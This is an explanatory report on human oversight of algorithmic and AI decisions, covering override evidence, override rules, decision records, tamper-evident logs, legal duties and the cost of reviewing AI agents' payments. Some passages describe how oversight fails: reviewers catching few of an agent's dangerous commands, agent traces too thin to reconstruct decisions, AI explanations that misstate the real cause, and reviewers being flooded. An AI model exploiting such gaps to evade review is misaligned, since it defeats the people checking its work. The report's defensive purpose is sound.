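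These results suggest restricting the grounds for overrides could help more than restricting their number. For example, a court could tell judges to disregard out-of-state addresses. It would struggle to restrict only the weaker judges, because estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the weaker ones reliably.

The study shows that most judges' overrides were poor, but not whether the judges were as confident in the bad overrides as in the good ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites more direct evidence from Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

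Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the child from 1 to 20. A fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen, across 11,802 referrals.

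Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others, so they had noticed something that the displayed score missed. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other screened-in families in that range. Selective labels affect this comparison as well, since nobody investigated the families whom staff screened out.

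Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff screened in 66% of all cases with that label and 57% of those that should not have had it. Rejecting a correct label was not always a mistake, because the score was only one of the factors that staff were supposed to consider. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score may have misjudged the family.

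The two workplaces differed in what people knew. Allegheny's staff heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing began, using the report that contained the algorithm's recommendation, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. This comparison can't prove that independent information explains the different results, but De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider access to the records a key factor. An organisation that wants good overrides should probably give people that access before it restricts their overrides.

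### Whether fewer overrides means better decisions

Even if most overrides are bad, restricting them reduces errors only if it prevents more bad overrides than good ones. Suppose loan officers make 100 overrides a year, of which 40 correct a mistake and 60 create one. Banning them all would leave the bank with 20 fewer wrong decisions. Suppose the bank instead requires a written justification, and overrides fall to 50. If the rule deters good and bad overrides in equal proportion, 20 good and 30 bad ones remain, so overrides add a net 10 wrong decisions instead of 20. But if hesitant officers with good reasons give up while overconfident ones carry on, 10 good and 40 bad ones might remain, for a net 30 wrong decisions.

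Something similar may happen to judges under public pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. More people were jailed, but misconduct rates hardly changed, possibly because the judges gave up good overrides along with bad ones. Elections aren't a formal restriction on overrides, but this finding shows that people can override less without deciding better.

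The findings also differ on whether override rates identify poor decision-makers. In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers who made more exceptions made worse hires, whereas the bail study found no significant link between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did. A cap on overrides would have been easier to justify in those firms than in that court. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work that identifies when capping exceptions is the best policy, but none of these studies tested a cap.

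Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Both differences are adjusted for small samples.

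An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, shows why the average can mislead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that analysis, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis finds a loss again in a newer and almost entirely different set of studies.

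These figures fit the argument for restricting overrides where the AI is better than the people using it, but they are indirect evidence. The experiments include writing and other creative work, and a team can do badly without anyone overriding the AI. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. In an exploratory finding, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This points away from overrides, because dividing a task is closer to escalating selected cases than to letting someone second-guess all of them.

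### Rules that organisations use

During the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, which ended in December 2017, Allegheny's default was to screen in cases labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's agreement to screen one out. They still screened out about a third of these cases. The rule may have discouraged some overrides, but the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the score.

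In the city where the bail judges worked, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly always in favour of detention. Overrides can therefore be almost entirely one-sided even when a supervisor must approve them.

Supervisors can also keep staff following a tool's recommendations after the tool has changed. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool used in American immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. If the change in the tool was a mistake, requiring a supervisor's approval made it harder to correct.

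Banks distinguish *low-side overrides*, which approve applicants below the cutoff, from *high-side overrides*, which refuse applicants above it. In their 2011 guidance on models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, told banks to track overrides and examine the reasons for them. The regulators treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need revision. A bank's duties today depend on the guidance now in force, but the reasoning is sound, because a bank that only capped overrides might never discover that its officers were right to depart from the model.

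American juvenile detention centres often use scoring sheets to decide which young people to hold before a hearing. These are usually simple point systems rather than AI. Reformers have commonly treated an override rate above roughly 15% to 20% as a warning that staff are ignoring the sheet, particularly when they detain young people whose scores favour release. A high rate is best treated as a reason to investigate, because it could mean that staff are careless or that the sheet omits something important, such as whether the young person has a safe home to return to.

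### A cockpit and a nursing home

Aviation offers the clearest case for a near-ban on overrides. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The air traffic controller, who could not see those instructions, told the Russian crew to descend. They obeyed him, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

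International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The system uses fixed rules, not AI, but the reasons for the restriction would also apply to an AI system. Crews have seconds to act. Each aircraft's system receives the other's instruction, which the controller may not know. Most importantly, each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. If each crew independently obeyed 95% of the time, both would obey only about 90% of the time.

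The American insurer UnitedHealth owned a company called naviHealth, whose tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving the hospital. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the tool to cut off care, told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and disciplined those who departed from it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so such a target would come close to banning overrides.

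UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the patients pursue their claim that the company had broken its contracts with them. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

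The plaintiffs put the tool's error rate at about 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed. This estimate also has the selective labels problem. Few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to, so the figure is weak evidence of how often unchallenged denials were wrong.

If the allegations are right, none of the reasons that justify the cockpit restriction applied here. Staff had days to decide, one patient's discharge didn't depend on another's, and a nurse at the bedside could see that someone still couldn't walk. A prediction based on averages may be excellent for planning beds but a poor reason to send a particular patient home.

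### Where the law limits restriction

Rules that rely on human involvement leave less room for restricting overrides. Under the draft British guidance, a reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision, and under California's rules, a reviewer must have the authority to make or change it. If the bank bans its officers from approving against the score, nobody reviewing its refusals has that authority. The refusals would then probably count as automated decisions in both places, even if an officer reads every file.

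A cap on overrides creates the same difficulty once an officer reaches it. Suppose she may depart from the model five times a month and has done so by the 20th. She can no longer change the next applicant's refusal, although she could have changed it for the same applicant earlier in the month. A cap is also hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will require that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation".

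Milder restrictions are easier to defend. Requiring a short written reason leaves the officer's authority intact, provided it doesn't take so much work that she avoids giving one. A list of permitted grounds needs an entry for reasons that nobody foresaw. Requiring a second approval moves the authority to the credit manager, who must then consider the file herself and be free to approve the override. The bank could also replace the cap with a review. If an officer overrode more than 10% of outputs in a month, a colleague would examine a sample of her files, including some in which she followed the model, but she would still decide her next cases herself.

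In TechDispatch, the EU's data protection supervisor defines a human operator as someone with the training to supervise the system and enough authority to override it. An officer who must sign refusals that she may not change doesn't meet that definition. TechDispatch also uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. An applicant who complained about the refusal at 91% would find the officer's name on the letter, although the decision belonged to whoever barred the officer from changing it.

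## Evidence capture: what must be recorded, and when

*Evidence capture* means recording, at the time of a decision, what someone would need to reconstruct it later. For example, a loan refusal letter with an officer's name on it doesn't show whether she was free to approve the loan. To find out a year later, an investigator would need to know what the model recommended, which limits applied to the officer that day and what was on her screen.

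Every decision-level control leaves a record, but evidence capture is a separate response when a trigger condition requires more than the usual entry. If the account number on an invoice is new, the payment system might save the supplier's email as well as the invoice. If a refused applicant complains, the bank might suspend the routine deletion of her file. If an officer wants to approve a loan against the score, the loan system might hold the approval until she writes down her reason, which also discourages some overrides.

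The system needs an enforcement point that holds the approval until the officer has recorded a reason. If it releases the loan first and asks for the reason afterwards, a busy officer may never write one. The bank also has to decide what happens when the recording software fails. Oswal and Cadeddu's system records actions that agents attempted and no rule covers. If that recording fails, the rest of the system carries on, because it refuses those actions anyway. But the bank allows an approval against the score only if there is a record of it, so the approval should wait until the system has saved one.

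### Logs, records and explanations

A *system log* lists what the software did, in order. For example, at 10:02 the bank's program called the model, which returned 0.91. Engineers use such logs to find faults, and one person's application may produce hundreds of lines. A *decision record* brings together what a reviewer needs to understand one decision, including facts that software doesn't generate, such as why the officer disagreed with the model's output. An *explanation* is what the bank tells the applicant. It must make sense to her, and it may leave out details such as how the bank detects forged statements.

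These documents can differ even when they describe the same decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons, including how to contest the removal. The platform also submits a version to a public database. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, found that none of the 35 fields in the database format covers how to challenge the decision. This is not necessarily a defect, because the database exists for transparency and has to exclude personal data. But someone with only the public entry could not tell where the user should complain.

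### One complete record

Suppose the officer reads the file of the applicant at 91% and approves the loan. A full record, with invented details, might look like this. The last column gives a question that becomes hard or impossible to answer if the bank deletes that field.

| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Application for 8,000 euros, 12 months of bank statements, employer's letter | Did the model have the right facts? |
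| Model version | Credit model 4.2 | Which other applicants might the same fault affect? |
| Output and confidence as shown | "Refuse", 91% chance of repayment | What did the officer override? |
| What the officer saw | Recommendation first, then the full file, including the letter | Could she have judged the case independently? |
| Control that fired | Full review for estimates up to three points below the cutoff | Why did a person look at this file? |
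| Threshold | Cutoff of 93% | Was "refuse" the correct result of the bank's own rule? |
| Who acted, and when | Officer 17, opened the file at 10:20, decided at 10:41 on 4 March 2025 | Did she have the authority, and enough time? |
| Reason | "Model treated parental leave as lost income. Salary resumed in January, statement page 9." | Did she have good grounds? |
| Final decision | Approved, 8,000 euros | What did the bank do? |
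| Later outcome | No missed payments by 4 March 2026 (added that day) | Do overrides like this one work out? |

Deleting the threshold from a record leaves a gap and can also mislead auditors. If the bank lowers its cutoff to 90% next year, an auditor who sees "refuse" beside 91% may look for a nonexistent software fault. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, which goes through because reviews start at 0.75. If the payment proves fraudulent, investigators need both numbers to ask whether the score was too low or the threshold too high. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes giving each such threshold a named owner and storing the threshold with every record it affects.

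Without the model version, the bank could still defend this approval, but it would struggle to find other parents whom model 4.2 had misjudged. Akhtar and Freeman describe how a reviewer's correction can stay in an email or ticket that the AI agent never receives, so the agent repeats the mistake. Recording both the reason and the model version lets the bank correct other files as well as this one.

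If the bank stores the file but not what the officer saw, an auditor may assume that she read the employer's letter when her screen showed only a summary. Without the times, the auditor cannot tell whether she read for 21 minutes or signed after ten seconds. Without her reason, the auditor cannot tell whether she judged the case carefully or did a favour for a friend.

Some fields overlap, which lets an auditor check one entry against another. She could work out which control fired from the estimate, the cutoff and an old copy of the rulebook, and could infer the final decision from the payout.

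The outcome of a single loan is weak evidence of whether the override was right. The model gave the applicant a 91% chance of repaying. If the officer thought the real figure was 98%, twelve months of payments would raise the odds that she was right by only about 8%. The bank needs the outcome field to compare hundreds of overrides, but the field stays empty for refused applicants.

Brandes uses a similar removal test to defend a list of ten questions that a record should answer. For each question, he takes a record that answers only the other nine and asks whether a reader can still explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, reproduce it and challenge it. By his list, the table should also state that the approval doesn't establish that the applicant could afford a second loan, that it depends on the employer's letter being genuine, and that nobody can recompute the officer's judgement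 from the file. If she had refused, the record should also state where the applicant could complain.

### Facts that exist only at the time

A bank that keeps its old rulebooks can look up last year's cutoff, but not what was on an officer's screen when a decision was made. In a forum discussion started by Phiri (2026), *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a commenter, Royce Priem, distinguishes durable facts from states that exist only when the decision happens, such as what a doctor saw before overriding an AI recommendation and whether she could still have intervened. A system must capture these states at the time, because later paperwork can't restore them.

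This limits which trigger conditions can work. A large amount or an override is visible before the decision takes effect, so it can trigger fuller capture. A complaint arrives afterwards, when the bank can preserve the records it already has but can no longer capture the screen.

Reasons also become less trustworthy with time, because the person giving them knows what happened next. American courts review a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes cites a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. One of his automated checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision. The check relies on the timestamp, which someone could falsify like any other entry.

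### Tamper-evident logs

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. A log becomes tamper-evident when each entry contains the hash of the previous one:

1. The system writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
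2. It adds the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates a new hash from both together, hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).
4. It signs the result with a secret key.
5. To check the log later, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares it with the stored one.

Three entries from the loan might look like this, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
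|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 4.2 returns 91%, "refuse" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Officer gives parental leave as her reason | 7c1e | 91af |
| 3 | Officer approves 8,000 euros | 91af | d350 |

If someone rewrites the reason in entry 2, the entry's hash changes, perhaps to b402, but entry 3 still contains 91af. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate and sign every later entry as well. The outcome added in 2026 is therefore a new entry that refers to the old ones, which stay unchanged. SAFR's audit log, which allows additions but no silent changes, could work this way.

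Oswal and Cadeddu, who built such a log, acknowledge that the chain doesn't stop an operator who controls both the database and the signing key from rewriting the history and signing it again. Anyone who holds an earlier copy could detect the change. The bank could make rewriting riskier by sending the latest hash to its auditor every evening.

A log can also pass every check and still be incomplete. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining ones still match. Oswal and Cadeddu say their own system once got this wrong. It must now report an exported set of records as incomplete whenever it cannot determine that the set is complete.

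Above all, the chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If a clerk records a phone call to the supplier that she never made, the hash preserves the false entry. Brandes constructed a record that hides a disagreement between the people labelling an item and reports their decision as unanimous, and it passed all of his automated checks. An investigator could expose it only with evidence from outside the record, such as a log that the decider didn't write. For the clerk, that would be the phone company's list of calls.

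### What the law asks for

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act cover the logs of high-risk systems. These and the Act's other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. An automatic log would record that model 4.2 returned 91%, but not why the officer disagreed. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI a right to learn the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank would struggle to explain these reliably without a decision record.

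Public authorities had to give reasons for their decisions long before AI. According to Brandes, the EU's Court of Justice requires EU institutions to disclose their reasoning clearly, and treats inadequate reasons as a defect even if the decision was lawful in substance. When an Australian Act requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence behind them. A benefits office could use the Australian standard as a fair minimum for its records. An entry such as "Refused following assessment" would not meet it, because it states no findings and refers to no evidence.

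### Guidance for financial controls

In February 2026 COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, which gives guidance on AI that writes text, produces code or acts through other software. The guidance covers the manufacturer's agent directly, since matching supplier invoices to purchase orders is one of its examples. The loan model produces only a score, so it falls outside the guidance's explicit scope, although COSO says the principles often apply to other kinds of AI.

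COSO treats an AI output as a claim that needs evidence. It recommends storing prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores, as far as a control requires them. For automated transactions, it also recommends attaching the reason for any override to the transaction record. Under this approach, the manufacturer would keep the supervisor's note with the record of the 18,400-euro payment instead of in her inbox.

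How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. In COSO's example, a company relies on the AI if a manager approves accounting entries based only on the AI's matching of those entries to supporting documents. The company then has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee repeats the matching herself, for all entries or a sample, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

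Companies could abuse that distinction if the employee simply confirms a match she has already seen. A record of what she saw first would help show whether the company really relies on the AI.

In *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making*, EY interprets the guidance as requiring documentation to exist within the reporting period in which a company relies on the judgement. COSO's text sets no such deadline, but EY's rule is a good one, for the same reason that courts distrust late explanations.

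### Measuring whether a record is good enough

Software can easily check that a form is complete, but such a check may reveal very little. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 faulty versions, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had empty answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions between entries. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer his questions were blank, which proves that a valid form can be worthless. Brandes designed both the records and the defects, so the proportions can't be generalised to real organisations.

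Brandes also examined 25 real statements from the Digital Services Act database, one per platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is tiny compared with the billions of statements in the database, and most of it came from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, with no independent second reader.

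A complete and truthful record can still describe a wrong decision. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a rule covered only changes made after a clinical trial had started enrolling patients, but the system applied it to an earlier change. All the automated checks passed. The purpose of the record is to let a reader find such mistakes, in this case by comparing the dates.

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scores whether the stored traces of AI agents contain enough to reconstruct a decision. Four sets of traces that looked alike scored from 0.458 to 0.833 on a twelve-field scale, where 1 is best. None of the traces met the conditions for *counterfactual replay*, which means rerunning a decision with something changed, such as the agent's permissions. In a constructed example, extra recording raised a trace's score from 0.542 to 0.667, enough to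 pass the release check. The study used existing traces and only one real testing system, so it shows that gaps occur but not how common they are.

A bank may also have perfect records and no idea whether its recent decisions were right, because the outcomes arrive months later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, measures that problem for a whole stream of decisions. The score is

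S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P),

where C is the share of recent decisions with known outcomes, F is how fresh those outcomes are, R is how reliable the evidence is, and P is how well it represents current cases. A is 1 unless C or R falls below a set minimum. If C is half its minimum and R is acceptable, A halves the whole score.

Solozobov tested the score on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes in the data and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. After 60 days without new outcomes, the score had fallen to 0.418 when nothing else had changed, below his suggested minimum of 0.5. It fell to 0.242 when the link between transactions and fraud had changed. His warning signals detected every case in which the transactions looked different, but missed those in which fraudsters changed their methods and the transactions looked the same, which no record of inputs and outputs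 could have revealed before the outcomes came in.

### Reasons written to satisfy the form

If the loan system requires a reason, officers may paste in "approved after review". The example records supplied with Brandes's own format had a similar problem, because they were generated from a template and gave the same instructions for a challenge even when their subjects were unrelated. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and reversed the changes afterwards.

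The bank can discourage stock phrases by asking for the fact that decided the case and where it appears in the file. "Salary resumed in January, page 9" takes little longer to write than a stock phrase, and a colleague can check it. Software can also flag identical wording across many records, though it can't tell whether a single answer is sincere.

Akhtar and Freeman propose recording how a reviewer changes the AI's case, as well as whether she approves it. In their design, AI agents submit arguments with sources, and a reviewer can accept, reject, edit or add to them. The system keeps the rejected arguments and the original wording of edited ones. This gives an auditor more to examine than a record of approval alone, but a reviewer could still accept every argument without reading it. The examples are illustrative, and one of the writers works for MongoDB, whose database the design uses.

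### Explanations that may not match the cause

The model's output may list the applicant's income as the reason for recommending refusal when something else produced the score. If the bank records this explanation as the cause, it may defend the decision on false grounds. The bank should record it as another output, labelled "explanation shown to the officer". It still matters as evidence because the officer may have acted on it.

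The bank can partly test the explanation if it has kept the input and the model version. It can correct the income, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the estimate stays at 91%, income probably wasn't the reason. With a language model that gives varying answers, the bank would have to run both the original and the corrected input many times.

Akhtar and Freeman avoid part of the problem by using a fixed formula to determine the result from the stored arguments, so an auditor can recalculate it without running any AI model. Each argument has a starting score, which supporting arguments raise and opposing arguments lower. In their invented warranty case, the reviewer's changes switch the winning cause of a fault from "sensor" to "linkage", and the record would show which changes did it. But in the existing software, the agent that writes an argument also sets its starting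 score, so the reason for that score remains hidden.

### Privacy and cost

Storage is often cheap. If the bank makes 100,000 loan decisions a year and keeps 2 megabytes for each, it needs 200 gigabytes. Staff time costs more. If recording reasons takes two minutes per decision, 500 overrides would take about 17 hours, whereas 10,000 refusals would take over 330 hours and probably produce many stock phrases. The bank could require reasons for every override and for a random sample of agreements.

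In *Governed Auditable Decisioning*, Solozobov proposes three levels of recording: required fields only, required fields plus some context, or everything. A case with a minimal record may later prove important, when the missing facts no longer exist. Keeping full records for a random sample of cases would at least show what the minimal records leave out.

Full records also put bank statements, family circumstances and staff working habits in one place, where a thief or a curious manager could misuse them. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, Oswal and Cadeddu store the names of its fields but not their values, because nobody has decided which values are safe to keep. An auditor would learn that the agent tried to send a "salary" to a "recipient", but not how much or to whom.

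Removing personal data from an old entry in a tamper-evident log also breaks the chain. The bank could keep the applicant's documents in a separate store and put only their hashes in the log. It should add a random value before hashing, or someone could guess a salary by trying every plausible figure. After the bank deletes the documents and the random value, the log still passes its checks, but nobody can confirm that page 9 showed a salary. The deletion date therefore has to fall after the last day the applicant, a court or the bank might need that confirmation.

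## Matching the response to the condition

An organisation can review, escalate, stop or restrict a decision, and has to choose which response fits the condition. Each row of the table gives a condition, the response to try first, and a fallback if that response fails or nobody is available to carry it out. The pairings are a starting point, and no standard prescribes them.

| Condition | First response | Fallback | Reason |
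|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI influence: the output takes effect unless someone objects | Review before it takes effect | Let the AI only recommend | Otherwise someone has to notice the mistake unprompted |
| High stakes, such as an amount above a set limit | Escalation to someone who answers for sums of that size | Hold the action until that person replies | One mistake costs more than many reviews |
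| The action is hard to reverse | Hold it before the irreversible step | Let the AI prepare the action and a person carry it out | A later correction may recover nothing |
| An error is likely, for example because the score is near the cutoff | Review | Escalation, if reviewers miss most errors of this kind | An hour of review finds more mistakes here |
| The case is unfamiliar | Escalation to a specialist | Decide without the AI output | Accuracy on past cases is a poor guide to new kinds of case |
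| The reviewer disagrees with the AI | A second opinion from someone who has seen neither answer | Escalation, with both sets of reasons | Either of them could be wrong |
| Too little time for a proper review | A smaller action that staff approved in advance | The least harmful default, also chosen in advance | A hurried review catches little |
| Nobody present has the authority | Escalation | Block | Closer attention doesn't create authority |
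| Evidence is missing | Deferral until it arrives, with a deadline | Escalation at the deadline | Nobody can check an output against a missing document |
| An incident is under way | Stop the affected agent and preserve its records | Stop every agent that might share the fault, and work by hand | Each further action may add to the harm |

Some of these conditions are judgements, so the organisation has to translate them into facts that software can check. "Unfamiliar" might mean a supplier's first invoice in a foreign currency. Several rows can apply at once. The 18,400-euro payment is hard to reverse and goes to an unfamiliar account, so the payment system holds and escalates it. The loan application at 91% is merely close to the cutoff, so an officer reviews it.

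### Legal requirements come first

Sometimes the law requires a particular response. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, under which an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". A bank that needs human involvement to stay outside that article therefore can't skip the review of some refusals to save money, or review them in name only.

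An employer has a similar problem if it reviews only the applicants its software scores highly. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* says the safeguard must cover every candidate, so the employer must either review the low scorers too or follow the rules for automated decisions when it rejects them.

Cost calculations are useful for choices that the law leaves open. For example, they can show which additional cases deserve a review, or whether a legally required review is good enough to be worth its cost.

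### What one review is worth

Suppose a large American company has an AI agent that proposes 2,000 supplier payments a day. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A review of one payment can change the outcome in two ways:

- The agent is wrong, with probability e, and the reviewer corrects it, with probability d. The company avoids a loss of L.
- The agent is right, with probability 1 − e, and the reviewer wrongly reverses it, with probability f. The company loses M.

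Here d is the catch rate and f is the wrongful reversal rate. If the reviewer misses a mistake or leaves a correct payment alone, the outcome is the same as without a review. The review itself costs c either way, so its expected value is

V = e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·M − c.

Take a payment whose amount doesn't match the purchase order. Sending it wrongly costs $5,000 on average, and stopping a correct payment costs $2,000 in late fees and delayed deliveries. The agent is wrong about 4% of such payments. Reviewers catch half of those errors and wrongly reverse 3% of the correct payments, and each review costs $15. Then

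V = (0.04 × 0.5 × 5,000) − (0.96 × 0.03 × 2,000) − 15 = 100 − 57.60 − 15 = $27.40.

If reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the first term falls to $40 and V becomes −$32.60, so the company would do better without the review. The review breaks even at a catch rate of about 36%, well above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught. If the law requires the review anyway, the company can give reviewers more time or better information, or stop using the agent for these payments.

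If the reviewer catches every error and never reverses a correct output, the formula reduces to Chow's rule, which sends a case to a person when e is greater than c/L.

The table recommends a second opinion when a reviewer disagrees with the AI because the reviewer can often be wrong. On the same figures, she would correct 200 wrong payments out of 10,000 and reverse 288 correct ones, so she would be right in only 41% of disagreements. Her overrides would still save money overall, because each correction saves $5,000 and each mistaken reversal costs $2,000. Second opinions would add fairly little work, since she disagrees with the agent in fewer than one case in 20.

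### When restricting overrides pays

Suppose the company now requires a colleague's approval for every reversal. Reviewers become more reluctant to depart from the agent, so their catch rate falls from 50% to 40%, but their wrongful reversal rate falls from 3% to 1%. The average cost of a review rises to $20. For the mismatched payment, V is now

80 − 19.20 − 20 = $40.80.

The restriction is worth $13.40 more per case, although reviewers miss more errors. Whether it helps elsewhere depends on how often the agent is wrong:

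| Agent's error rate | Value with free overrides | Value with restricted overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$49.40 | −$19.80 |
| 2% | −$23.80 | $0.40 |
| 4% | $27.40 | $40.80 |
| 6.5% | $91.40 | $91.30 |
| 10% | $181.00 | $162.00 |

Setting V to zero gives the error rate at which a review starts to pay:

e* = (f·M + c) / (d·L + f·M).

This is about 2.0% with restricted overrides and 2.9% with free ones. On these figures, the company should skip the review below 2.0%, restrict overrides between 2.0% and about 6.5%, and let reviewers override freely above that. When the agent is nearly always right, almost every case is a chance for the reviewer to spoil a correct payment, but missed errors become the more expensive risk when the agent is often wrong.

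These thresholds assume, optimistically, that the restriction prevents two-thirds of the bad reversals but only a fifth of the good ones. The studies of hiring managers and bail judges didn't test such a restriction. If it instead halved both rates, a review of the mismatched payment would be worth only $1.20, and the company should not restrict its reviewers.

### Four reviewers and 2,000 payments

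The company has four reviewers, who can each handle 45 cases a day. Together they can review 180 payments, or 9% of the 2,000. The agent's payments fall into three groups:

| Type of payment | Number a day | Error rate | Better override rule | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank account | 100 | 10% | Free | $181.00 |
| Amount doesn't match the order | 300 | 4% | Restricted | $40.80 |
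| Everything matches | 1,600 | 0.5% | Restricted | −$29.90 |

The best plan is to review all 100 payments to new accounts and 80 of the mismatched payments, which is worth about $21,400 a day. If the same staff instead reviewed the first 180 payments to arrive, they would typically get 9 to new accounts, 27 with mismatches and 144 in which everything matched. That would lose about $1,600 a day.

The other 220 mismatched payments would also justify a review, but nobody has time for them. A fifth reviewer would be worth about $1,800 a day (45 × $40.80) after the cost of her time. Until the company hires someone, it could lower the agent's payment limit for mismatched invoices, which would at least cap the loss from each mistake.

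Having the same reviewers check more payments is unlikely to help. If four people had to cover all 2,000 payments, each would have 500 a day, or less than a minute per payment. Each review would cost less, but the catch rate would also fall.

The company also needs spare review capacity. If its trigger conditions select 180 payments on an average day, the reviewers will fall behind on about half of all days. If they select 150, and payments trigger reviews independently of each other, more than 180 will arrive on fewer than one day in a hundred. Real payments cluster more than this, because invoices pile up at the end of the month. A fraudster could also send many suspicious but harmless invoices to keep the reviewers busy.

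### What oversight costs

The reviews in the best plan cost $3,100 a day. If the AI costs 10 cents per payment, running it costs $200 a day, so people account for 94% of the total. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* argues that companies focus on model choice and token costs (the charges for the text a model processes) because these are the most visible expenses. McKinsey considers it more productive to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify the reviews that need costly human work.

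The share of the bill that goes to oversight varies too much for one company's figure to be a good guide for another. If the company reviewed 20 payments a day at $15 each, the share would drop from 94% to 60% with the same agent and reviewers.

McKinsey's advice can also go wrong if a company measures only the savings. The number of exceptions falls when suppliers send better invoices, but also when someone relaxes the trigger conditions and lets more mistakes through. Similarly, a shorter review form that saves $5 per case loses money overall if it lowers the catch rate for mismatched payments from 50% to 40%, because the additional missed errors cost $20 per case.

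### Canada's impact levels

Public frameworks usually assign responses by sorting systems or actions into tiers, without estimating the value of each review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns one of four impact levels to each system that federal departments use for administrative decisions. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are often reversible and brief. Level IV decisions have a very high impact, and their effects are often irreversible and perpetual.

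Under the directive's 2023 text, systems on the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. On the two upper levels, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. The department's deputy head must approve a Level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system.

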